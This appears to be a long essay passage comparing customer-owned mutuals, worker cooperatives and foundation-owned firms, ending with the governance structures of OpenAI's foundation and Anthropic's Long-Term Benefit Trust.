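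Conversion also freed these firms from two legal limits. Building societies must raise at least half their funds from members and put at least three quarters of their lending into residential property. Some of the shift toward wholesale funding therefore came from lifting a legal restriction, and managers might have used the new freedom whoever owned the firm. The legal change is a less convincing explanation of why the converts cut savings rates, which they had already been free to do.

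No society has converted since 2000. One reason is that since 1997 the remaining societies have required new members to sign over any conversion windfall to charity. A society with this rule is hard for an outside investor, human or not, to buy. But the rule also weakens its members' ownership, because conversion was the only way they could turn their claim on the reserves into cash.

### Credit unions and banks after 2008

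American credit unions give each member one vote, regardless of account size, and restrict membership to people with something in common, such as an employer or a town. Credit unions pay no income tax, which banks consider an unfair advantage.

*Credit Union and Bank Subprime Lending in the Great Recession* (Li and van Rijn, 2024) reports that 23.6% of commercial banks' mortgages in 2006 were subprime, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit, compared with 3.6% of credit unions' mortgages. It also finds that banks failed more often and had more overdue loans than credit unions just after the crisis. The paper's models adjust for differences between the lenders, their borrowers and the states they operated in.

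Credit unions also kept lending when banks cut back. Cororaton (2019), in *Banking on the Firm Objective*, used over 130 million loan applications to compare lending by banks and credit unions in the same neighborhoods before and after the crisis. She focused on standard mortgages that government-sponsored agencies buy, because the agencies impose the same strict conditions on every borrower. Loan growth at banks and credit unions moved in parallel until 2008. Afterwards credit unions lent 10 to 20 percentage points more, at lower profit margins.

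Cororaton then tried to rule out other explanations. Credit unions hadn't gained an unusual number of members, so borrowers switching to them didn't seem to explain the gap. Evidence on the taxes banks actually paid didn't support the idea that credit unions' tax exemption was responsible. The gap also remained when she looked only at credit unions that accept anyone living in the area, which would know no more about their borrowers than a local bank does. But credit unions almost never become banks, and her comparison includes no firms that changed ownership, so something else that makes credit unions cautious and steady could still play a part.

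*Is There Help Indeed, if There is Help in Need?*, by Aghabarari, Guettler and colleagues, controls for demand more directly. It looks at Brazilian businesses that borrowed from a credit union and from another kind of bank in the same quarter, so the business's need for money is the same in both cases. In the 2008 crisis, the credit unions reduced their lending by less than the other banks did.

The evidence on prices is more uneven. Bubb and Kaufman (2013) found that credit unions' credit cards had lower interest rates and penalty fees than those of investor-owned issuers. Cororaton found no difference between credit unions' and banks' mortgage rates after the crisis, so members benefited mainly from being able to get a loan at all. Recent British figures come mostly from an interested party, the Building Societies Association. It estimated that building society savers were £450 million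 better off than bank customers in the first half of 2019 (*Savers £450 million better off with building societies*).

### Vanguard and the price of a fund

The American fund company Vanguard is in effect a mutual, because its funds own the management company and the people who invest in the funds own the funds. Vanguard reports that its funds cost investors an average of about 0.07% of their money a year at the end of 2024, compared with roughly 0.44% in the rest of the industry. On 10,000 dollars, the difference is about 37 dollars a year.

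Most of that gap probably exists because Vanguard specializes in index funds, which copy a list of shares and are cheap to run, while many competitors sell funds with well-paid managers who pick shares. The difference can disappear for the same product. In 2025 Vanguard's main exchange-traded fund tracking the S&P 500 charged 0.03%, and so did the equivalent from BlackRock, which has shareholders. Fidelity, which is owned by a family and company employees, has offered some index funds with no fee since 2018.

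Ownership may matter even when customer-owned and investor-owned firms charge the same prices. Investor-owned fund companies may have cut their fees because customer-owned Vanguard did, in which case their customers benefit too. Similarly, a strong credit union may lead the banks in its town to offer better rates, and comparing their rates with its own would then understate its effect.

### Do the managers keep the surplus?

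The standard objection to mutuals is that nobody makes the managers work for the customers. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, describes depositors as owning a mutual bank without controlling it. Most depositors either sign their votes over to the managers or don't vote, and no outsider can buy up shares and replace the board. Managers can therefore keep part of the surplus as high pay, pleasant offices or an easy life. They also have a reason to keep the bank safe, because they would lose these benefits if it failed.

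If this waste were large, mutuals should cost more to run, and their costs should fall after they convert to stock ownership. The evidence doesn't show this consistently. Mester found that mutual savings and loans in California produced an inefficient mix of services in 1982, but that by 1991, after a decade of deregulation, stock institutions were less efficient on average. *Mutual to stock conversion, information cost, and thrift performance* (1997) attributes the poor long-run returns of American thrifts that converted in the 1980s mainly to the extra cost of running a stock company. Results for life insurers are mixed. Shiwakoti and colleagues cite one study that found better efficiency in companies that converted between 1995 and 2004, and another that found no improvement in earlier conversions.

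Managers' pay tends to rise after conversion. In earlier work on the British conversions, Shiwakoti and colleagues found large increases for chief executives and directors, and concluded that the prospect of higher pay was one of the main reasons for converting. Running costs also rose relative to assets, compared with the societies that stayed mutual. Managers of a mutual may be able to waste some money, but those who converted seem to have taken more of the surplus for themselves, and more openly.

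Conversion can also transfer a mutual's reserves to its new owners. Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox, in *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, argue that early American conversions brought capital to thrifts that needed it, but that since the early 1990s most converting thrifts already had plenty. The later conversions mostly moved value from members to insiders and outside investors. The amount is less certain. Cagle and Porter, in *Conversions of Mutual Savings Institutions*, found that buyers of newly issued shares earned an initial return of about 7%, no more than buyers of new shares in other thrifts, although reports had put the figure above 20%.

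Members have little control even over very large decisions. In 2024 Nationwide, by far the largest building society, bought the bank Virgin Money without asking its members to vote. Virgin Money had earlier taken over the healthy part of Northern Rock, so the purchase returned that business to mutual ownership sixteen years after the state rescued it.

### Growth, and the order in which things changed

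Conversion usually raised a lot of money quickly. Savings banks in Massachusetts that converted in 1986 raised about 1.1 billion dollars, enough capital to support growth of around a sixth in the state's total banking assets. They had to lend it when property prices in the region were near their peak. Simons (1992) found that converted thrifts in New England took more risks, lost more and failed more often than mutuals, despite their extra capital. Some of this would have happened under any owner who received that much cash in 1986. Shareholders' desire for profit and the pressure to use their money both encouraged risk, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the two effects.

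Mutual ownership doesn't guarantee caution either. In *The Paradox of Success*, Samy (2011) studied British building societies from 1880 to 1939, when none had shareholders in the ordinary sense. Their willingness to take risks still differed before and after the First World War, and between large and small societies. Samy looks to growth, competition and managers' self-interest for an explanation.

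The effect on risk is the best supported of the three, because it appears in two American crises and under different research designs. There is less evidence on prices, but Heffernan's before-and-after comparison is strong, and the loss to British customers was lasting. The effect on growth is the hardest to attribute to owners' wishes, since a firm that can sell shares can grow faster whatever its owners want. A fair part of the customers' advantage in a mutual seems to arise because no one else is in a position to collect the profit. Members don't have to be attentive owners to get this advantage, but it benefits people only if the customers are people, since a mutual would pass its surplus on to AI customers in the same way.

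## Plywood cooperatives and other firms owned by workers

Workers who own a firm want good pay and secure jobs from it, whereas customers who own one want low prices. In a *worker cooperative*, the people who do the work elect the board, usually with one vote each, and divide what remains after the firm has paid its other costs. Such firms are uncommon. Even in Italy, which has more of them than any other market economy, cooperatives employed only about 4% of workers in 1996, according to *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006).

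### A firm that maximizes income per worker

Ward (1977), in *The Firm in Illyria*, a reprint of an article from 1958, assumed that a firm run by its workers would maximize income per worker instead of profit. Benjamin Ward had Yugoslavia in mind, where workers managed firms that the state owned. Income per worker is

v = (pQ − F) / L

where p is the price of the product, Q the quantity sold, F the fixed costs, such as rent, and L the number of workers.

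Suppose the baker had sold her first shop to its staff. The shop earns 3 dollars a loaf after paying for flour, and it owes 300,000 dollars a year in rent and interest however much it bakes. Each extra baker adds less bread than the last because they share the same ovens.

| Members | Loaves a year | Income per member at 3 dollars a loaf | Income per member at 4 dollars a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
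| 9 | 150,000 | 16,667 | 33,333 |
| 16 | 200,000 | 18,750 | 31,250 |
| 28 | 264,575 | 17,633 | 27,082 |

Members earn the most with 16 members when bread sells for 3 dollars a loaf, but with nine when it sells for 4 dollars. At the higher price, the sixteenth member adds bread worth about 25,400 dollars a year but takes home 31,250, so the others would earn more without her. Having 16 members was best at 3 dollars only because each newcomer takes on part of the rent, and the rent matters less when bread sells for more.

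An investor-owned shop that paid its bakers 18,750 dollars a year would also employ 16 people at the lower price, but 28 at the higher one. So when customers want more bread, the investors' shop bakes a third more and the cooperative bakes a quarter less. Ward's firm also responds oddly to higher rent, since another 75,000 dollars of fixed costs would raise the best number of members at 3 dollars a loaf from 16 to 25.

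Economists argued about this result for a long time, although *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel 1995) points out that Ward himself showed it wasn't robust. Real cooperatives have good reasons not to shrink in good years. Seven of the sixteen bakers would have to leave, and few people would vote for that without knowing whether they were among the seven. Most firms can also respond to a higher price by buying more of something other than labor, and Pencavel and colleagues note that the prediction is then uncertain even in theory.

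Selling memberships can remove the problem too. At 4 dollars a loaf, a seventeenth baker would cut the income of the other sixteen by about 390 dollars each, or 6,200 in all. But she would earn about 12,100 dollars more than in her old job, so she could pay them for their loss and still be better off.

Pencavel (2018) suggests a more realistic model in *Worker Cooperatives*, a set of lecture notes. In it, a cooperative decides how many members to have about as often as how many machines. Between those decisions, it adjusts hours and materials to suit the typical member. When prices change, members keep their jobs but their pay changes.

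### The plywood mills

Mills in the Pacific Northwest made nearly all US softwood plywood in the 1950s, and cooperatives made between a fifth and a quarter of it. The first cooperative, Olympia Veneer, was founded in 1921. Members usually owned one share each, earned the same hourly wage whatever their job, and elected a board from among themselves. The board hired a manager, who often owned no share. The cooperatives used the same technology as other mills, and each mill was too small to influence the price of plywood or logs.

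Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, collected data on 41 mills in Washington state for even-numbered years from 1968 to 1986. Eleven were cooperatives, 21 were conventional mills with a union and 9 were conventional mills without one. They compared each mill with its own average over the years, so lasting differences between mills don't affect the results. Craig and Pencavel's estimates imply roughly these changes when the price of plywood rises by 10%:

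| Percent change | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | 9.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| Unionized mills | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| Non-union mills | −0.2 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 15.1 |

The same figures apply to a fall in the price, with the signs reversed. In a slump, cooperatives cut their members' pay almost in proportion to the price and kept everybody working the same hours. Unionized mills cut jobs and hours but barely changed the hourly wage. The estimates for non-union mills are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

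Unions account for part of this contrast. A regional contract, usually for two years, set pay at the unionized mills, and the unions were reluctant to accept cuts. But this is also partly a result of ownership, since members of a cooperative have no separate owner to bargain with.

Plywood cooperatives didn't cut output when the price rose, contrary to Ward's model. Their output rose with the price in the 1992 estimates and hardly moved in Craig and Pencavel's later sample of 34 mills, where no estimate of the response was reliably below zero. In both samples it rose less than at other mills, which matters to buyers because a high price is a sign that builders want more plywood. In slumps the cooperatives kept running, and rival mills complained that this pushed prices down further, which presumably suited builders.

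In their later paper, Craig and Pencavel mainly compare how much plywood mills made from the same hours of work, logs and machinery. They estimate that cooperatives made 6% to 14% more than the conventional mills closest to them in size. Only seven cooperatives had complete enough data, and in a simpler version of the calculation the difference could have arisen by chance. Craig and Pencavel conclude that worker ownership brought neither a large gain nor a large loss in efficiency.

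Cooperatives did save on supervision. Surveys by the political scientist Edward Greenberg found one or two supervisors per shift in cooperatives and six or seven in conventional mills. Members watched one another and the manager, whereas Alchian and Demsetz thought a team needed a monitor who keeps the surplus. One manager recalled having had "250 bosses" before the mill passed to a private owner.

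Greenberg found that the cooperatives were by far the most dangerous places to work in the industry. Their members may have reported injuries more readily because there were fewer supervisors to object, but Leon Grunberg later concluded that reporting didn't explain the whole gap and that safety was a very low priority. The workers seem to have accepted these risks to themselves even though they ran the mills.

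### Evidence from Italy, Uruguay and the Basque Country

Plywood is one small industry, so evidence from Italy is a useful check. Pencavel and colleagues compared about 2,000 yearly records of cooperatives with more than 150,000 of investor-owned firms from 1982 to 1994, and linked them to workers' social security records. When a firm's sales were 10% above their usual trend, wages were about 1% higher in cooperatives and 0.3% to 0.5% higher in investor-owned firms. Employment was about 2.5% higher in cooperatives and almost 4% higher in investor-owned firms.

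These gaps are in the same direction as those in plywood but much smaller, perhaps because many Italian cooperatives followed union pay scales. The comparison is also harder to interpret, because a firm that hires more people will usually sell more, whereas a mill can't affect the price of plywood. Still, cooperatives added workers when demand rose, and higher fixed costs had no clear effect on their employment, so there was little support for either of Ward's odd predictions.

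Pencavel and colleagues also followed people who moved between the two kinds of firm, and estimated that a worker earned about 14% less in a cooperative. In Ward's model, members should earn at least as much as other workers, or they would leave. Actual members may accept lower pay in return for a steadier job and a say in running the firm. Cooperatives were also free at the time to ignore the minimum pay in industry-wide agreements, which may have lowered their wages regardless of what members wanted.

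Burdín and Dean (2009), in *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives*, used social security records covering every cooperative in Uruguay from 1996 to 2005, which included a severe banking crisis. Their findings on pay and jobs broadly match those from Italy and the plywood mills.

Burdín (2013), in *Essays on Worker-Managed Firms*, then used monthly records from 1997 to 2009 to study whether the Uruguayan cooperatives lasted. After he left out the smallest firms and adjusted for taxes, cooperatives were 29% less likely than conventional firms to close at any given time. If 10 of every 100 conventional firms closed each year, about 7 of every 100 cooperatives would, and after ten years 48 of every 100 cooperatives would still be open, compared with 35 of every 100 conventional firms. Leaving out the smallest firms matters because 64% of all Uruguayan firms had fewer than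 six employees, compared with only 9% of cooperatives (Burdín and Dean, cited in *The Performance of Workers Cooperatives*).

Cooperatives survived better in booms as well as recessions, so members staying because they can't find other work doesn't fully explain the result. Burdín links their survival more to stable employment than to flexible pay. He also warns that people who choose to join cooperatives may differ from others in ways that help a firm last.

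Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country of Spain with almost 100,000 workers, cut pay by 8% in 2009 instead of making the mass job cuts seen at other companies, according to *Worker Cooperatives and the Financial Crisis*. It laid off some hired workers but couldn't dismiss members. Members accept pay cuts partly because the savings stay in a firm they own. Employees of an ordinary company can't easily tell whether a pay cut is necessary, because the owners gain from it either way. *Assessing Mondragon* (Arando, Freundlich and colleagues, 2010) found that the group's record doesn't support the prediction that cooperatives hold down employment.

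A later study, *Can worker cooperatives stabilize employment during recession*, covers a long recession and the recovery. When demand fell, cooperatives lost fewer jobs than comparable firms, but their pay and profits fell further. When demand rose again, cooperatives in construction and less knowledge-intensive services, which make up more than 70% of the total, increased employment by more than conventional firms did, whereas members in Ward's model would have kept the new income for themselves.

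### Why so few firms belong to their workers

If cooperatives last at least as long as other firms, they must be rare because few people start them or because they don't grow. Raising money is one obstacle. In the 1980s, shares in several of the most profitable plywood mills cost more than $80,000 each, which could be most of a worker's wealth. Mills tried to keep shares affordable for working households, which limited how much money the mills could raise. Banks worried that members would pay themselves before repaying a loan, so they usually asked for a mortgage on the mill's property or a ceiling on members' pay. The most common outside lender was a federal agency, the Small Business Administration, which helped only borrowers who couldn't get private loans.

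Members also have their savings and their wages tied up in the same firm, and could lose both if it fails. This risk may be partly why plywood shares were so cheap. Craig and Pencavel found that shares at three cooperatives cost far less than the extra income they brought, so membership was profitable for anyone who could afford it.

The economist Gregory Dow, who has written two books on worker-managed firms, traces many of these difficulties to a difference between capital and labor. An investor can sell her shares to a stranger in minutes, because money is the same whoever supplies it, but a worker can't sell her labor separately from herself. Whoever buys a member's place in a cooperative has to take over her work, so there are few buyers. The boards of the plywood cooperatives had to approve each sale, and usually made the buyer work a trial period first.

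Hansmann puts more weight on disagreement. Workers with different jobs have more to disagree about than investors do, such as pay, hours or which department to close. He observes that employee-owners typically do very similar work, as the plywood workers did. Equal pay also has a drawback where skills differ. Burdín found that high earners, whom he took to be the most able, were more likely than other members to leave Uruguayan cooperatives, especially where pay was most equal. Yet the more equal cooperatives needed fewer supervisors, so a cooperative that raised pay at the top to keep its best people might have to spend more on supervision.

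Worker-owners seem to agree more easily when they share a background. The founders of Olympia Veneer were mostly skilled workers of Scandinavian descent, and the owners of San Francisco's cooperative garbage companies were mostly of northern Italian origin. When plywood production moved to the American South, the cooperatives didn't follow.

Some cooperatives disappear because they do well. When a member of the imaginary bakery retires, the others can replace him with an employee on 18,750 dollars a year instead of a member on 31,250, and share the difference. Olympia Veneer bought out departing members until only a few of its workers held shares, and a large plywood corporation bought it in 1954. Italian law weakens the incentive to sell, because a member who leaves gets back roughly the capital she put in and has no claim on future profits.

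### One product, one price, different owners

Cooperatives and investor-owned mills made plywood side by side for about 70 years, with similar machines and at similar prices, but they responded differently to slumps. Cooperatives cut everyone's pay, while unionized mills laid off some workers and kept most of the others at the same hourly wage. The optimist's argument begins with the claim that the firms that last are the ones looking for profit, but competition leaves owners more choice than this claim suggests. Within the limits competition sets, a firm's choices depend on who holds the residual claim.

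But every owner in these studies was human. A mill worker wanted steady work because he had a family to support and might not find another job nearby. The investors in a rival mill wanted profit, but they or their heirs would eventually spend it on much the same things that workers bought with their wages. Plywood mills therefore can't show how differently a firm would behave if its owner needed neither wages nor anything that people buy. A cooperative of AI agents, with one vote each and equal shares, would presumably protect whatever its members valued, and those rules wouldn't make it care about people.

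## Foundation-owned companies, from Novo Nordisk to OpenAI

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, is controlled by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no owners. A foundation that controls a business is called an *enterprise foundation*. Denmark has more than a thousand of them, and enterprise foundations also control large companies in Germany and Sweden. No AI system yet owns a firm, so these foundations provide the best evidence of what happens when a chain of ownership does not end with a person.

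### A charter instead of an owner

A founder sets up an enterprise foundation by giving it shares and writing a charter that states its purpose. In Denmark, the founder can't take the shares back, her children can't inherit them, and nobody can buy the foundation. Its board has to follow the charter and usually chooses its own new members. A government regulator can remove directors who break the rules, but it doesn't tell the board how to run the business.

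The non-distribution constraint also binds the directors. The directors of the baker's foundation may pay themselves a reasonable fee and save some of its money for a bad year, but they can't pay themselves a dividend, or sell the bakery and keep the proceeds. The constraint restricts how profit is used, but not how much the bakery earns, so the bakery may charge as much for bread as any other shop.

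Directors can get around the rule by overpaying. If the foundation buys a building from a director's brother at twice its value, the accounts show an expense and no payout. Catching this depends on outsiders, and few have a reason to look. In the United States, usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Some foundations also exist to support a family. The founders' descendants are among the beneficiaries of the foundations behind the German supermarket chain Aldi.

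### Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Bosch

| | Novo Nordisk | Carlsberg | Bosch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's share of the capital | about 28% | about 30% | 94% |
| Foundation's share of the votes | about 77% | about 77% | none |
| Who holds most other votes | stock market investors | stock market investors | a separate trust (93%) |
| Who chooses the people in control | mainly the foundation's own board | the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters | the trust's own partners |
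| Where the foundation's money goes | medical and scientific research | research and the arts | health, education and other causes |

At Novo Nordisk, the foundation's special shares carry ten times as many votes as the listed ones, and the foundation's charter forbids selling them. The company paid about 51 billion kroner in dividends for 2024, of which about 14 billion went to the foundation's investment company and 37 billion to other investors. The investment company reinvests what the foundation doesn't give away, and the foundation awarded about 10 billion in grants that year. So most of the residual claim on Novo Nordisk still belongs ultimately to people, although they can't outvote the foundation.

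The brewer J.C. Jacobsen left Carlsberg to a foundation whose five directors are professors. In 2007 they relaxed the charter's rule on how much of the company's capital the foundation must hold, so that Carlsberg could sell new shares and buy part of a British rival. The foundation kept its majority of the votes. A foundation seldom has enough spare cash to pay for a large expansion, so its share of the profit tends to shrink when its company grows quickly.

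Bosch, the German engineering company, separates ownership from control. A charitable foundation owns nearly all the capital and receives nearly all the dividends, but has no votes. A trust holds the votes, and its partners, who include current and former managers, have almost no claim on the profit. The partners keep most of the profit in the company. These arrangements do not guarantee jobs, and in September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts in Germany.

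### Do companies need owners?

Economists have several reasons to expect such firms to do badly. The directors in control don't receive the profit, outsiders can't take the company over, and the foundation has most of its wealth in one business. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance: Do Companies Need Owners?* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies with others listed in Copenhagen and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well in both stock returns and accounting profit. Herrmann and Franke (2002) also found that foundation ownership didn't hurt performance among German firms.

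Stock returns are a weak test of how well an owner runs a company. If investors expect a foundation to waste money, they pay less for the shares and then earn a normal return on the lower price. Accounting profit avoids this problem but can still mislead, because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. A small stock exchange also has few companies to compare.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned firms borrow less than other firms, replace their managers less often and survive longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that employees of these firms also stay longer and earn more. Campaigners often say foundation-owned firms are six times as likely as others to last 40 years. Part of that gap probably exists because founders usually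 hand over companies that are already large and settled, while many other firms fail young.

Long survival doesn't prove that a firm is efficient, because a firm that owes nobody a payout can survive on a very low return. For the same reason, the 2019 paper on artificial superintelligence predicted that ownerless firms would outgrow the rest. This hasn't happened in Denmark, which has had enterprise foundations for about 150 years. Foundations control some of its largest companies, but mostly because founders gave them those companies.

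*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares Danish foundation-owned companies to find what makes some foundations better owners than others. It uses a measure called managerial distance, which is high when the foundation and the company are formally separate, for example because different people sit on the two boards. Companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen explain this by arguing that directors who don't help run the company can judge it from outside, like a "virtual owner". The finding is a correlation, though, and well-run companies may be more likely to keep the two boards separate.

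### The fight over Novo Nordisk's board

A dispute at Novo Nordisk in the autumn of 2025 showed how a controlling foundation, which has no owners, can behave when its company is in trouble. The company had lost ground to the American drugmaker Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. It replaced its chief executive in August and announced about 9,000 job cuts in September, more than a tenth of its staff.

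The foundation's directors also wanted a new company board, while Helge Lund, the company's chair, and his colleagues proposed only adding a few people with new skills. In October the company announced that the two sides couldn't agree, and that Lund and the six other independent directors would leave. On November 14 shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been Novo Nordisk's chief executive, to chair the company as well. Norway's sovereign wealth fund declined to support him, which made no difference because the foundation had about 77% of the votes.

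The foundation's directors acted much like impatient investors, although none of them had a claim on the profit. They had other reasons to care, since the foundation's grants depend largely on the company and Sørensen had spent most of his career there. But the outcome reduced the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful, because Sørensen now led both the company and the foundation that was supposed to judge it. The other shareholders can't remove him if he does badly.

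Prices are a better test of whether a foundation puts people before profit than the dispute, in which both sides wanted Novo Nordisk to sell more. In 2024 the US Senate's health committee pressed the company over Ozempic, which had a list price of 969 dollars a month in the United States and cost 59 dollars in Germany. American insurers usually pay less than the list price, but the gap was still very large. *What Do Shareholders Want?* implies that a foundation that cares about health could do more good with a small price cut than with grants worth the same amount. But Novo Nordisk's foundation must also provide a stable basis for the company's business, and its grants come out of the profit, so its board has reasons to prefer the grants.

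### Steward ownership

Founders who want something similar without a large foundation have turned to *steward ownership*, in which people committed to a company hold the votes but can't sell them for a gain. Profit can pay wages, repay investors, fund growth or go to a cause, but the people in control can't take it as owners.

The best-known example is Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company worth about 3 billion dollars when its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave it away in 2022. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to a trust that the family helps run. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects land. It receives the profit that Patagonia doesn't reinvest, which the family expected to be about 100 million dollars a year. Chouinard wrote that "Earth is now our only shareholder". People chose this purpose and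 benefit from a healthy planet, but wild land may benefit too, even where nobody visits it.

Critics pointed out that the family kept a good deal of control while avoiding the capital gains tax of perhaps 700 million dollars that it would have owed on a sale. The family did pay about 17.5 million dollars in tax on the gift to the trust, and it received no deduction for the gift to Holdfast, because Holdfast is a kind of nonprofit that may fund political campaigns. By early 2024, Holdfast had given away more than 71 million dollars, some of it to political groups, according to the New York Times.

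In Germany, a group of law professors proposed a new type of company, which became known as the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. Suppose the baker put 25,000 dollars into such a company. When she retired, she would get back only that amount, however much the bakery was worth, and pass her votes to a successor bound by the same limit. If the company closed, the remaining assets would go to another locked company or to charity. The members could still pay themselves salaries.

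Business groups objected that German founders can already use foundations. Other critics worried that a lock meant to last forever would bind generations who had no say in it, and that such companies would struggle to raise money or might help families avoid inheritance tax. Someone also has to enforce the lock, because all the members might agree to break it. One suggestion is compulsory outside audits, which German cooperatives already have. The government that took office in 2025 promised in its coalition agreement to create the new form. Until such a law is in force, founders have to rely on more complicated arrangements, such as giving an outside foundation a small share with a veto over any sale.

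### OpenAI's foundation

A 1969 tax law stops most private foundations in the United States from holding more than 20% of a company, so there are few American enterprise foundations. The largest exception is the foundation that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The limit doesn't apply to that foundation because it counts as a public charity.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that sold equity to investors and gave some to staff. The nonprofit stayed in charge, and investors agreed to limit their profit to at most 100 times their investment. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that it would change this structure. In a public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, leading AI researchers and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan because they expected it to take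 control away from the nonprofit.

After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control, and ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that only the Foundation appoints the company's board. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so there was little managerial distance between the two.

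The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. A tax filing valued its interests in OpenAI at about 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025, including 26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about 41 million dollars that year, or 25 cents for every 1,000 dollars of those assets. It had begun the year with only about 14 million dollars on hand, so its giving in 2025 is weak evidence of how generous it will be.

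But the Foundation can't expect dividends soon. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Until OpenAI makes a profit and pays dividends, the Foundation can make large gifts only by selling or donating shares.

### Anthropic's trust

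Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, separates control from money more sharply, somewhat as Bosch does. It has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry no right to profit. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to the seven founders and gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other questions, including the election of the remaining directors.

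The trust's majority on the seven-seat board is weaker than it sounds. The trust elects three directors on its own, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the trust and the founders disagreed, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote.

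In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust, and that the trust will really run the company only once enough founders have left. Even then, he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check what it allows.

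The trustees choose their own successors, and it isn't clear who would act if they neglected their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but this one serves a purpose rather than particular people. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and large long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* observes that shareholders might well sue a trustee who harmed the company, but presumably wouldn't sue one who let it take profitable risks with safety.

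The trust has no claim on the profit, so it isn't a non-human claimant. The profit belongs to ordinary shareholders, including the founders, who each hold between 241 and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's holding was worth between 23 and 24 billion dollars at the close of the first day of trading. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

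### Staff and suppliers with a share of the profit

Both companies designed their structures to protect the board from shareholders who want profit, but *Amoral Drift* argues that a private AI company faces more pressure from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with very large claims on future profit. The drift that Hart and Zingales describe begins instead with a bid for a public company whose scattered shareholders sell. An AI developer depends on a small number of researchers and on computing that few companies can supply. If those researchers and suppliers leave, the board keeps its legal powers but controls very little.

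The chapter's main evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Many employees had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

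The episode doesn't prove that money was the motive. The board explained its decision poorly, and employees may have acted out of loyalty or fear that the company would collapse. Altman himself had no shares. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now regrets this, and that his co-founder Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Staff can also act out of concern for the mission, as when a group worried about safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The argument therefore depends on staff caring more about the value of their shares than about the mission, which becomes more plausible as the shares become more valuable. Anthropic's share sale made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

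OpenAI's restructuring arguably made the Foundation itself another superstakeholder. If OpenAI's value rises by 10%, the Foundation's shares gain about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. A director who wants to fund cures for diseases therefore has a good reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. Anthropic's trustees have no such reason, so they should find it easier to say no to something profitable. They also have less reason to notice if the company is badly run.

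Defenders of these structures can point to the companies' public statements. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company also warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for them to complain later. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the filing, which he takes to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

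### What a cap on profit can do

Weiss finds in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that caps on investors' profits are often ineffective or easy to get around, although in principle they should make investors care less about maximizing profit. Many of the largest investors in AI companies are technology firms that want something besides a financial return, such as early access to a model or a customer for their data centers. An investor can also profit through a contract with the company, because the cap applies only to the shares.

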